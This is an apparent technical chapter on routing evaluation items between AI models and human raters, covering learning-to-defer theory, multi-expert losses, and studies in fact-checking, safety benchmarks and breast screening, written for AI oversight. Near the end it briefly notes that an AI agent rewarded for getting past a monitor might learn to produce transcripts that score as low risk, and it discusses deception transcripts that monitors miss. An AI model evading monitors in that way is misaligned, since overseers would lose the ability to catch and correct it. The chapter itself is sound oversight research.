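Let *M*(*x*) be the model's chance of being right on item *x*, *H*(*x*) the human's chance, and *c* the cost of asking. The developer should defer when

*H*(*x*) − *c* > *M*(*x*)

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove that this rule makes the fewest errors when there is no penalty for asking the human. If there is a penalty, it is subtracted from the human's side of the comparison.

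Take three claims from the nursing home's letter, and suppose the developer will pay for the manager's time only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

| Claim | Model's chance | Manager's chance | Manager's chance less cost | Who should judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 60% | 40% | 35% | Model |
| Hardship fund | 85% | 99% | 94% | Manager |
| Inflation rate | 97% | 98% | 93% | Model |

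On average, this division gets 2.56 of the three claims right, compared with 2.42 for the model alone. A threshold of 80% would send the manager only the loan claim, which the manager is worst at judging. That would get 2.22 right on average, fewer than if the developer never deferred.

A fixed threshold is optimal if the human is equally likely to be right on every item. Madras and colleagues prove that their more general method then reduces to threshold rejection.

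The chances in the rule must reflect all the information the router has about the item, including the model's answer. In the earlier example of two calibrated evaluators, following the more confident one got 140 of 200 items right. A router that also used data on how often each was right when they disagreed would get 156 right.

### When the human's time is limited

Now suppose the manager takes a bookkeeping course and is then right about loans 70% of the time. The manager is now more accurate than the model on all three claims, but has time to check only one. Checking the loan would give 2.52 right answers on average, compared with 2.56 for the fund and 2.43 for the inflation rate. The manager should check the fund because their advantage over the model is 14 points there, compared with 10 on the loan and 1 on the inflation rate. A rule based on the model's confidence would again choose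 the loan.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves the general result that the developer should rank items by the human's advantage over the model and fill the human's quota from the top, even if one evaluator is better at everything. Economists call this principle comparative advantage.

The quota works like a penalty for giving an item to the human. In the example, any penalty between 10 and 14 points leaves the manager with only the fund. Developers rarely know the right penalty beforehand, so Wu and colleagues adjust it as items arrive. With a quota of 10%, a counter rises by 0.9 whenever the human gets an item and falls by 0.1 whenever the model does, but never drops below zero. The penalty is proportional to the counter, so giving the human many items raises the penalty for giving them more. But these quotas are targets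 as well as limits. If the developer sets the human's quota too high, some items will go to the human even though the model would judge them better.

### Learning from past items

Madras and colleagues introduced the name "learning to defer" for training a model to take the human's strengths and weaknesses into account. The algorithm needs past items, each with the right answer and the human's answer. It learns a classifier, which chooses an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or the human's.

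The deferral loss counts the errors of the whole system. It is 1 if the final answer is wrong, whether it came from the classifier or the human, and 0 otherwise. This count is hard to minimise directly. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss, but a tiny change usually alters no decisions, so the count stays the same and gives no direction for the next step. Researchers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

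Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. If the task is to judge a sentence, the network scores "accurate", "inaccurate" and "defer", and a standard formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on one item is

−ln *q*(right answer) − *r* ln *q*(defer)

where *q* is the share for each option, and *r* is 1 if the human was right and 0 if not. The term −ln *q*(right answer) is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the right answer's share grows. The term −*r* ln *q*(defer) penalises a low share for "defer", but only if the human was right. If the human was wrong, this term vanishes, and any share given to "defer" is wasted because it leaves less for the right answer.

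For example, suppose the shares are 50% for "accurate", 20% for "inaccurate" and 30% for "defer", and the sentence is inaccurate. The loss is 1.61 if the human was wrong and 2.81 if the human was right. In the second case, the network can reduce the loss by raising the share of "inaccurate", "defer" or both.

Over many items, the loss is lowest when each option's share is proportional to its chance of being right. Suppose sentences are accurate 70% of the time and the human judges them correctly 80% of the time. The best shares are then 0.7/1.8 (39%) for "accurate", 0.3/1.8 (17%) for "inaccurate" and 0.8/1.8 (44%) for "defer". "Defer" has the highest share because 80% is more than 70%, so the network defers, as the optimal rule requires.

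This property, called consistency, guarantees that whatever minimises the surrogate loss also minimises the actual number of errors, if the network can represent any rule and has unlimited data. Real networks meet neither condition. Mao describes later work showing that, with a restricted set of classifiers and rejectors, minimising this loss may fail to find a perfect combination even when the set contains one. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the early versions for several experts have the same weakness.

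An inconsistent loss can fail more obviously. Mozannar and Sontag adapted Madras and colleagues' original loss for a test with ten kinds of images, and the network learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so training never favoured deferring.

### Training in one stage or two

One-stage training learns the classifier and the rejector together, which lets the classifier specialise in the items it will keep. Mozannar and Sontag illustrated the benefit with simulated data from two groups, where the human was an expert on one group and the classifier could draw only a straight boundary. A classifier trained on both groups may fit neither. Over 200 trials, joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 points, but only when the researchers stopped rewarding the classifier for items the human got right.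 Joint training with the standard loss did no better than separate training.

Two-stage training starts with a finished classifier and learns only when to defer. It suits oversight better than one-stage training because the model judge is often a large language model that the developer cannot retrain. It is also safer when people are unavailable. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that one-stage training produces a classifier that is weakest on the items it would normally hand over to humans, and it has to judge those items itself when no humans are available.

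With either kind of training, deferral can raise accuracy while making errors less fair. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a human moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The moderator's rate of wrongly flagging tweets as hateful or offensive was 3 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English. The gap was 23 points for the classifier and 45 for a system that followed whichever of the two had the higher estimated chance of being right. A developer who adds a fair human therefore still needs to check the combined system's errors for each group.

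### Several experts

When several people are available, the developer compares the model's chance of being right with each person's chance minus their fee, and chooses the highest. For example, the loan might go to the accountant and the hardship fund to the manager. Mozannar and Sontag's loss can be extended to several people by giving the network a separate "defer" option for each person and the loss a separate term for each person who was right.

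*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding experts can make the classifier underfit, meaning it fails to learn patterns it could have learned, even though the rule never has to defer to the extra experts. In one test, the simulated experts were each best at recognising five breeds of dog. With one training loss, going from 4 experts to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0%, although the new experts covered new breeds.

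This happens because every expert takes some of the shares. Suppose sentences of some kind are accurate 80% of the time. With one human who is right 70% of the time, the best shares for "accurate" and "inaccurate" are 47% and 12%. With nine such humans, they fall to 11% and 3%. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 8, so the network can more easily confuse the two answers when data are limited.

Liu and colleagues propose rewarding only one expert per training item: the one the network currently scores highest among those who were right. With 20 dog experts, this cut the error rate to 41.3%. They also tested it on two image collections labelled by real people. On one, going from two people to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the old loss, but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with the new one. On the other, the error rate rose with both losses, though less with the new one.

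Rewarding a single expert creates a different problem, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. Training lowers the scores of everyone else who was right, so the network can keep choosing an expert with a small early lead and stop choosing a rare specialist. In a simulation, a network trained this way never chose the specialist on items that both the specialist and others had judged correctly. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately, so experts do not compete with one another or with the classifier's answers, and their network chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. In an image test with 8 to 32 simulated experts, its accuracy stayed at about 92%, one point above the classifier alone, whereas rewarding one expert gave about 86%.

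This remedy is close to the simplest two-stage method, which estimates the model's and each person's chance of being right and compares the estimates. If a developer starts with a finished model judge, adding people cannot make that judge underfit, but the developer still needs enough data to estimate what each person is good at.

### Sending advice with the item

A developer may also choose what information to send with a deferred item. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for obtaining the loan contract and 10 for using the accountant's time. The table adds these penalties to each evaluator's error rate.

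| Evaluator | Error without contract | Total cost | Error with contract | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 25% | 25 | 22% | 27 |
| Accountant | 20% | 30 | 3% | 18 |

Without the contract, the model is a better choice than the accountant. But the best choice is the accountant with the contract, and a developer who chose the evaluator before choosing what information to provide would miss it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) proves that the optimal policy compares the evaluators, each with the advice that helps them most, which may be no advice.

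They also show that a natural surrogate, which multiplies a loss for choosing the evaluator by a loss for choosing the advice, can be inconsistent. Suppose one evaluator has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first evaluator without advice. But one version of the surrogate in effect scores each evaluator at twice the square root of the product of its two costs. The scores are 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so it picks the second because it counts the first evaluator's high cost with advice, even though the best choice doesn't use advice.

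Their own method compares each combination of evaluator and advice with a reference evaluator who works without advice. Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of items, and a combination errs on 10% of the items the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The combination's error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Because the reference has judged every training item, items for which the developer did not buy the advice still improve the estimate.

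The method assumes that the developer can test every evaluator both without advice and with any advice they have received. This is easy if the evaluators are models. But an accountant who judges the same loan twice will remember the first attempt, so with human evaluators the developer would need separate groups or a way to correct for the repetition.

### Missing answers and changing teams

Many of these methods need an answer from every person on every training item, which is rarely affordable. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 images and only the correct labels for another 50,000. They trained a network to predict whether the human would err, and used its predictions in place of the missing answers. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of test images. A system that separately estimated how likely the classifier and the human were to be right, then compared the two, was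 right on 95.1%. The human answers came from real annotators, but the images showed only ten kinds of everyday objects and animals.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that also handles missing answers and limits how much work each expert gets. The method alternates between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model. The paper itself proposes using conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

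Alves and colleagues need only one person's answer for each item. They train one model on the whole team's answers to predict whether a given person will judge a given item correctly. Pooling the answers helps when there are few from each person. A separate program then assigns a batch of items to the team to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The developer sets these limits when the batch arrives, so the system doesn't need retraining when an analyst takes a day off. On fraud alerts, the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine analysts were simulated, because the researchers lacked a large public dataset with answers from several people.

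People's reliability can change as well as their availability. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) update the rule after each item. Their algorithm is given the list of available evaluators and gets feedback only on whether the one it chose was right. Under their assumptions, its average excess loss over the best fixed rule of the same kind shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of items. With 1,000 times as many items, the guaranteed limit on that excess is about a tenth as large.

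To detect changes, the algorithm sometimes picks an evaluator at random, even one that seems worse. When monitoring an AI agent, this could send a dangerous plan to a weak checker. A developer could have the usual evaluator judge those items too and act on the more cautious verdict, but this would add work and cause more false alarms.

### How well the assumptions fit oversight

Oversight data are much scarcer than labelled photographs. Shi and colleagues' collection has 3,957 items spread over eight very different tasks, and their trained model could barely predict which knowledge questions people would get right. Without useful information about where people are strong, a router has to use the same value of *H*(*x*) for every item, and the optimal rule becomes a fixed threshold again. Threshold rejection is therefore reasonable in that case, but even a rough average of *H*(*x*) for each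 type of task could improve on it.

Right answers are often missing too. If the developer uses the human's answers instead, the human counts as right on every item. The optimal rule then becomes a threshold of 1 − *c* on the model's chance of agreeing with the human, and more data cannot reveal the human's mistakes. This is acceptable if the question is what that particular person prefers, but not if it is whether the loan calculation is correct. Learning from each new item does not solve the problem, because Wu and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both assume that the developer soon finds out whether the chosen evaluator was right.

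The methods also assume that people judge a deferred item as they would have judged it anyway. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers had selected them so that its best guess was right on half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each kind of message.

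Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants told of the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but the researchers did not measure effort. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions in which participants were and were not told of the deferral. The drop came from photographs the AI got wrong, on which participants who saw only the AI's guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. The researchers do not expect the same pattern in every task or with every kind of expert.

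*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people about a deferral can also do harm. In the study, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients described in writing, each of whom could have any combination of three conditions. The AI gave predictions for some conditions and deferred on others, mostly those where it would have been wrong. On the deferred conditions, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Unnecessary treatment hardly changed. The clinicians had confirmed they understood that a deferral was not a prediction either way, but some may still have read it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

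Deferral raised accuracy in one experiment and increased missed treatments in the other, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction to *H*(*x*). They need to measure people's accuracy on items the system has deferred, showing them the same message they will see in practice. In the clinical study, overall accuracy was 62% without AI and 55% on deferred conditions, a difference that could be chance. If the difference is real, the optimal rule would keep the answers of a model that is right 58% of the time, but a developer relying on the 62% figure would defer to people.

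## What routing has achieved in fact-checking, safety tasks and breast screening

Researchers have tested most deferral rules on photographs or with simulated experts. Four recent studies tested routing on written material that is closer to oversight work. Two dealt only with fact-checking, and in both, dividing the work beat the better evaluator by 1.6 percentage points. The other two covered a wider range of tasks and found gains of less than one point.

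### Fact-checking sentences from Gemini

Jain and colleagues drew their 1,918 sentences from a realistic sample of Gemini's answers to users. They trained a model to check a sentence by splitting it into separate claims, searching the web for evidence on each, picking out quotations, explaining what the evidence implies, and rating each claim and then the whole sentence. They ran the model 50 times per sentence and threw out any output in the wrong format. They used the most common rating as the model's verdict and the share of outputs with that rating as its confidence.

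The raters did their own research without seeing the AI's work, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, their majority verdict 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. The routing rule used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 62% and the raters' majority verdict otherwise, and it was right 89.3% of the time.

The first row of this table follows from the other two.

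| Sentences | Number | Raters right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more than 62% confident | 1,638 | 82% | 92% |
| AI 62% confident or less | 280 | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| All | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% |

The raters judged about 30 more of the 280 uncertain sentences correctly than the AI did. Those 30 are 1.6% of all 1,918 sentences, which accounts for the whole gain in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The uncertain sentences were somewhat harder for the raters too. Their accuracy was 11 percentage points lower on these sentences than on the rest, while the AI's was 32 points lower.

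Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they tested it, which probably inflates the result a little. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI. The threshold also worked when they repeated the ratings with people who had more practice, and accuracy rose to 90.3%. But they reused the sentences and AI verdicts, so nobody has yet shown that the threshold works on new sentences.

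The gain also takes a lot of human work. Getting 5.5 ratings on each of 280 sentences takes about 61 hours at the raters' average pace, or two hours for every additional correct verdict. The true figure may be higher, since the uncertain sentences probably take longer to check. A developer building a reference set for testing might find this worthwhile, but one who has to check a million sentences a day would not.

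### Working out when to automate

Jain and colleagues found their threshold by trying many values. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) shows how to calculate a threshold from a single measured curve.

Suppose an AI estimates the probability *x* that a statement is true, and that its estimates are calibrated. If the developer automates the decision, the verdict will be "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. The chance that this verdict is right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees the AI's estimate judges the statement correctly. The developer should automate when

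*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

This is the optimal deferral rule from the previous section, without the penalty for using the person's time and with the person's accuracy measured under the conditions they will work in.

A person who weighed all the evidence perfectly would be at least as accurate as the AI, because they could repeat its verdict when they had nothing better to go on. If everyone weighed evidence this well, the developer would have no reason to automate except to save money. Automation raises accuracy only because people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

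Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve using statements written from Wikipedia articles, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. In July 2024, they had 1,501 people recruited on Prolific judge 30 statements each. Participants saw the AI's estimate, could search the web, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The table gives four points on the curve.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Automatic verdict right | Person right | Better choice |
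|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Automate |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Automate |

The two accuracies cross at about 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy gives people the statements in between and automates the rest.

The same curve shows how much the AI should tell people. If half the statements in a batch have an estimate of 0.24 and half 0.81, people who see the exact estimates are right on 76% of the statements on average. People who learn only the batch's average estimate, about 0.53, are right on roughly 63%. The exact estimates help because the curve sags in the middle. When a curve is convex, meaning it has this shape throughout, hiding or blurring the AI's estimate never helps.

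This reasoning makes the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Accuracy must not depend on how the AI words the estimate, or on whether a group of statements rated 0.5 is all toss-ups or a mix of obvious truths and obvious falsehoods. To test the approach, Agarwal and colleagues used the July curve to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tried all five on new participants in September 2024. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

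| Policy | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest and see the AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people judge the rest without the estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see the estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without the estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

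With full automation, 73.3% of statements would have been judged correctly, so the best division of work gained 1.6 points. Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI's estimate, who did better than predicted from the curve. Statements on which the AI was confident were probably easier for people too, which slightly violates the assumption.

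Showing people the AI's estimate helped a good deal when they judged every statement, but it added only 0.2 points once the AI had taken the confident cases, a difference that could be due to chance. On the statements left to people, the estimate was too close to 50% to be much use. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. An elaborate interface for showing people the AI's assessment of the statements left to them may be wasted effort, at least if the assessment is a single number. Jain and colleagues gained a further two points by showing raters the AI's search results and quotations, which contain much more information.

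To estimate how much better any rule could have done without knowing the right answers, Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the AI's estimate with each participant's stated probability. The model was 75.3% accurate, and the simple division was within half a percentage point of that.

People did worse than the AI when it was confident, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. When participants called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1 points. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, but this did little to worsen their own judgement.

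### What a better model leaves for people

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues could reuse the curve with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the curve describes people. They replaced GPT-4o's estimates with Sol's for 5,000 of the statements. The next table shows the calculated results for GPT-4o as used in the experiment and for Sol with web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
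|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People judge everything and see the estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people judge | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The researchers estimate that the best division gains 2.3 points with GPT-4o and 0.4 with Sol. With Sol, people would still judge about one statement in seven, but most of these lie close to the crossing points at 0.33 and 0.69, where a person is barely better than the automatic verdict. Each extra correct answer took about 20 human judgements with GPT-4o and would take about 35 with Sol. Having people make every decision was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but would be 3.4 points worse with Sol.

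Even the 0.4 points may be too high, because nobody in the experiment saw Sol's estimates. The calculation assumes that people would do as well on the statements that are hard for Sol as they did on those that were hard for GPT-4o. Sol can search the web, so the statements that are still hard for it may be ones with obscure or contradictory evidence, which people would also find difficult. Some of the remaining errors are also not real errors. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the reference answer and found the reference wrong or ambiguous in 12. If a person changed Sol's answer to match the reference in such a case, the score would rise, but the change could make the verdict worse.

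Sol's result also casts doubt on the other experiments, since newer models have surpassed all the ones they used. Routing may still be useful for other tasks, however. Wikipedia statements are among the most public kinds of knowledge, so one would expect people to stop being useful for checking them early. A similar calculation for claims about which services a nursing home still offers might give a very different result.

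### Mixed questions and deception

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing would work outside fact-checking. They used 634 questions to rescale the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and kept 952 for the test. One rule sent a question to the raters if GPT-5-mini's confidence was below a threshold. Another also required the raters' confidence to be high, and a third required the raters' confidence to be higher than the model's. The best rules scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone.

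That gain amounts to four questions. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. A standard test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish a gain that small from no gain. They had planned for the larger gain that Jain and colleagues found, and calculated that detecting even that would take about 1,500 questions.

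Three of the four questions came from FACTS Search, a collection of questions that require looking things up, and one came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On the other six collections, the best rules did not change the score. Xu and colleagues also examined the questions in each collection on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Of the 20 in FACTS Search, the raters got nine right and the model six. Of the 102 in the other collections, the raters got 34 right and the model 40. So in fact-finding, people did better than the model on the questions where it was least confident, as Jain and colleagues had also found, but in the other collections such questions were hard for both.

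Shi and colleagues tested routing much more widely, in 260 set-ups. Each combined one of eight datasets with a confidence signal, a way of rescaling that signal, and a pairing of a model with a group of raters. In half of the pairings, the raters had worked with a model's help. For each set-up, the researchers tried the available routing rules and reported the best result. These results averaged 0.3 points below the score of whichever evaluator was better on that dataset. This is a poor result, since picking the best rule after seeing the test results should have made routing look good. But the comparison is demanding, because a developer may not know beforehand which evaluator is better on a given kind of task.

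There is also a pattern that the average does not show. The table below gives the results of one of the rules, applied to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and unaided raters. The rule uses the model's and the rater's confidence to predict how likely each is to be right, then takes the answer of whichever is more likely.

| Dataset | Better evaluator alone | Routed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Sonnet, 81.2% | 86.2% | +5.0 |
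| CulturalBench | Sonnet, 72.8% | 74.3% | +1.5 |
| Liar's Bench | Raters, 46.9% | 48.0% | +1.1 |
| SHADE-Arena | Sonnet, 68.9% | 69.8% | +0.9 |
| Attune | Sonnet, 53.4% | 52.4% | −1.0 |
| BBEH-Safety | Sonnet, 49.2% | 47.1% | −2.1 |
| Diff-Aware | Sonnet, 84.5% | 79.3% | −5.2 |
| SafeAgentBench | Raters, 84.7% | 79.3% | −5.4 |

When every question counts equally, this rule beat Sonnet by 0.9 points, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. The average over set-ups is negative partly because it gives the 58 questions in Diff-Aware about as much weight as the 1,227 in CulturalBench. The rule again clearly succeeded only on the two datasets about facts, where it gained about 30 correct answers in total, as many as it gained overall.

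The loss on SafeAgentBench, the household-robot tasks, looks avoidable. Shi and colleagues fitted each rule to the training data from all tasks together, so the rule could not learn that raters are better at this one. Giving every SafeAgentBench item to the raters and everything else to Sonnet would have added about one point overall, slightly more than the router did. That comparison is made in hindsight, but the 129 training items for this dataset might have been enough to show that the raters were better. A developer should probably choose the better evaluator for each kind of task before trying more complex methods within it.

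Some of the rules barely divided the work. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the rule in the table always used the model's answer, so it got all 418 questions that only the raters answered correctly wrong. A simple threshold sent the raters 54 of the 3,163 questions and got 15 of those 418 right. With Sonnet, the rule in the table switched 83 more questions to the raters than a plain comparison of confidence did, which corrected 17 errors and introduced 16.

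The routers did worst on the datasets most directly related to safety. On the household tasks and the two deception datasets, three routers all missed the same 59% of the corrections that raters could have made. One router used agreement among the model's answers, and the other two were versions of a router based on the question's wording. Switching between them would therefore not have helped much with deception. On the other five datasets, all three missed the same corrections only 3% or 4% of the time.

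Shi and colleagues also trained several routers on Qwen3.5-9B with access to the model's internals, but none consistently beat the better of the two evaluators, human or model. One router used only the question and learned from past items whether to prefer the human. It sent 95.8% of the questions to the raters and got 13 more right than it would have by sending them all.

### Why the results differ

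The four studies differ in how much the model outperformed people, how well its confidence predicted which questions people would do better on, and how much their errors overlapped.

| Study | Model's lead over people | Accuracy where the model was unsure | Gain over the better evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 7.1 points | People 71%, model 61% | 1.6 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 4.4 points | People 62%, model 50% | 1.6 points |
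| Xu and colleagues | 19.0 points | People 35%, model 38% | 0.4 points |
| Shi and colleagues (Sonnet) | 2.4 points | Varied with the task | 0.9 points |

Routing is harder when the model is much more accurate than the raters. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the raters alone were right on 8.9% of questions and the model alone on 27.9%. The break-even ratio, the risk divided by the opportunity, was therefore 3.1, compared with 1.2 for Sonnet and its raters.

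The lead doesn't fully explain how much routing gained, since Sonnet's lead was the smallest of the four and routing still gained less with it than in the fact-checking studies. For Jain and colleagues, the break-even ratio must have been at least 1.6, given the AI's error rate of 12.3%. Their router exceeded that ratio, which was higher than the one Shi and colleagues' router had to exceed.

Overlap between human and model errors explains even less. In Xu and colleagues' study, the published accuracies imply a correlation of about 0.29 between GPT-5-mini's errors and the raters' errors. Shi and colleagues measured a higher correlation, 0.41, yet saw a larger gain. Neither fact-checking study reports a comparable figure, but Agarwal and colleagues found that people's and GPT-4o's probability estimates were only weakly correlated among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20).

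The remaining explanation is the confidence signal, which had several advantages in the fact-checking studies. Each study dealt with one kind of task, so a given level of confidence meant much the same thing throughout. Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times per sentence, which gives a fine-grained score, whereas Shi and colleagues ran theirs five times and often got five identical answers. Most importantly, uncertainty about a fact often has a cause that a person can address. If a model's searches turn up conflicting pages, someone can open them and see which is out of date. When a model is unsure about a logic puzzle, a lay rater is usually no better placed to solve it, and a model that has missed a lie is often confident in its answer.

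This last explanation fits the FACTS Search results in both of the wider studies, but it is partly a guess, because no experiment has changed only the task while holding the model, the raters and the number of tries constant. Running Sonnet 50 times on each deception transcript would test directly whether the finer score separates its errors any better.

### Breast screening

Hospitals have tried dividing breast screening work between people and AI on a far larger scale than any oversight experiment. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so most of the mammograms they read twice are from healthy women.

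The Swedish trial, called MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a workflow with AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. Radiologists in the AI group could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due.

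| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial did rule out a substantial increase in them, which was its main aim.

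The result is impressive, but it does not establish complementarity in the sense used for the other experiments. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show that radiologists and AI together beat the AI. It also changed two things at once, so the extra cancers may have been found because second readers were assigned to the right women, or because the AI showed radiologists where to look, which is assistance. A screening programme that finds more cancers also scores better on the share found, even if some of the extra ones would never have made the woman ill. The number of interval cancers is a better guide to whether fewer dangerous tumours were missed, but the evidence on that measure is weaker.

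In the German study, PRAIM, the AI labelled examinations as normal on the radiologist's list when it was confident that they were. If it found an examination highly suspicious, it raised an alert only after the radiologist had marked the examination as normal. The alert showed the suspicious area and asked for a second look, and the radiologist could reject it.

Eisemann and colleagues reported the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, and radiologists used the AI for 260,739 of them. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment for differences between the groups. With AI, they also called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

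In the same study, the AI's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses in women whom a radiologist had been about to clear. Radiologists sent on 8,032 examinations that the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of those women had cancer. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a radiologist who sees "normal" on the list may look less carefully. They still suggest that the second check mostly caught cancers the radiologists would have missed, and that some cancers would also have been missed without the radiologists.

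PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because it did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they could see its "normal" label before choosing. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such corrections may not remove all the bias. They also had no figures yet on interval cancers, so they could count the cancers that radiologists found but not those they missed.

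### What carries over to oversight

Breast screening results can be checked against right answers that most oversight lacks. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, and many missed tumours become apparent over the next two years. But if a monitor fails to flag a transcript in which an AI agent lied, the lie may never be discovered.

A developer can borrow MASAI's method of comparing cancers found at screening, which did not depend on knowing about every tumour. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have had about the same number of cancers, and the workflow that found more was the more sensitive one. The developer could assign agent transcripts at random to two monitoring workflows, have specialists investigate everything that either one flags, and compare the number of confirmed problems per 1,000 transcripts. The investigations would need to confirm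 problems dependably, as biopsies confirm cancers, and the developer would need a great many transcripts if problems are rare. The comparison would show which workflow catches more problems, but not how many both miss.

Both designs are also worth copying because they keep at least one person on every case and use the AI to direct extra attention, which limits the damage when the AI's score is wrong. PRAIM's alert also comes after the radiologist has formed a view, so the AI's assessment of a suspicious image cannot influence the first reading. The alert would have caught the kind of error that confidence-based routers miss, where one side is certain but wrong, if the other side disagreed strongly enough to trigger it. For the nursing home's letter, the manager would mark each sentence first and then see only the model's high-confidence objections.

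The savings are less likely to transfer. MASAI could cut radiologists' work by 44% because the standard was two readings per woman. Most AI outputs today are not read by anyone, so keeping one person on every case would add work. The thresholds do not transfer either. Makers of screening software can train and check their risk scores on past images with known outcomes, but a developer who monitors for deception has few such records. Tumours also don't adapt to the software, whereas an AI agent whose training rewards it for getting past a monitor might learn to produce transcripts that get a risk score of 1.

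## Splitting one evaluation into subtasks

Routing the nursing home's letter as a single item lets one of its errors through. A developer can avoid this by splitting the evaluation, which takes four steps:

1. Decompose the evaluation into smaller questions.
2. Estimate who can answer each one.
3. Collect the answers.
4. Recombine them into a verdict.

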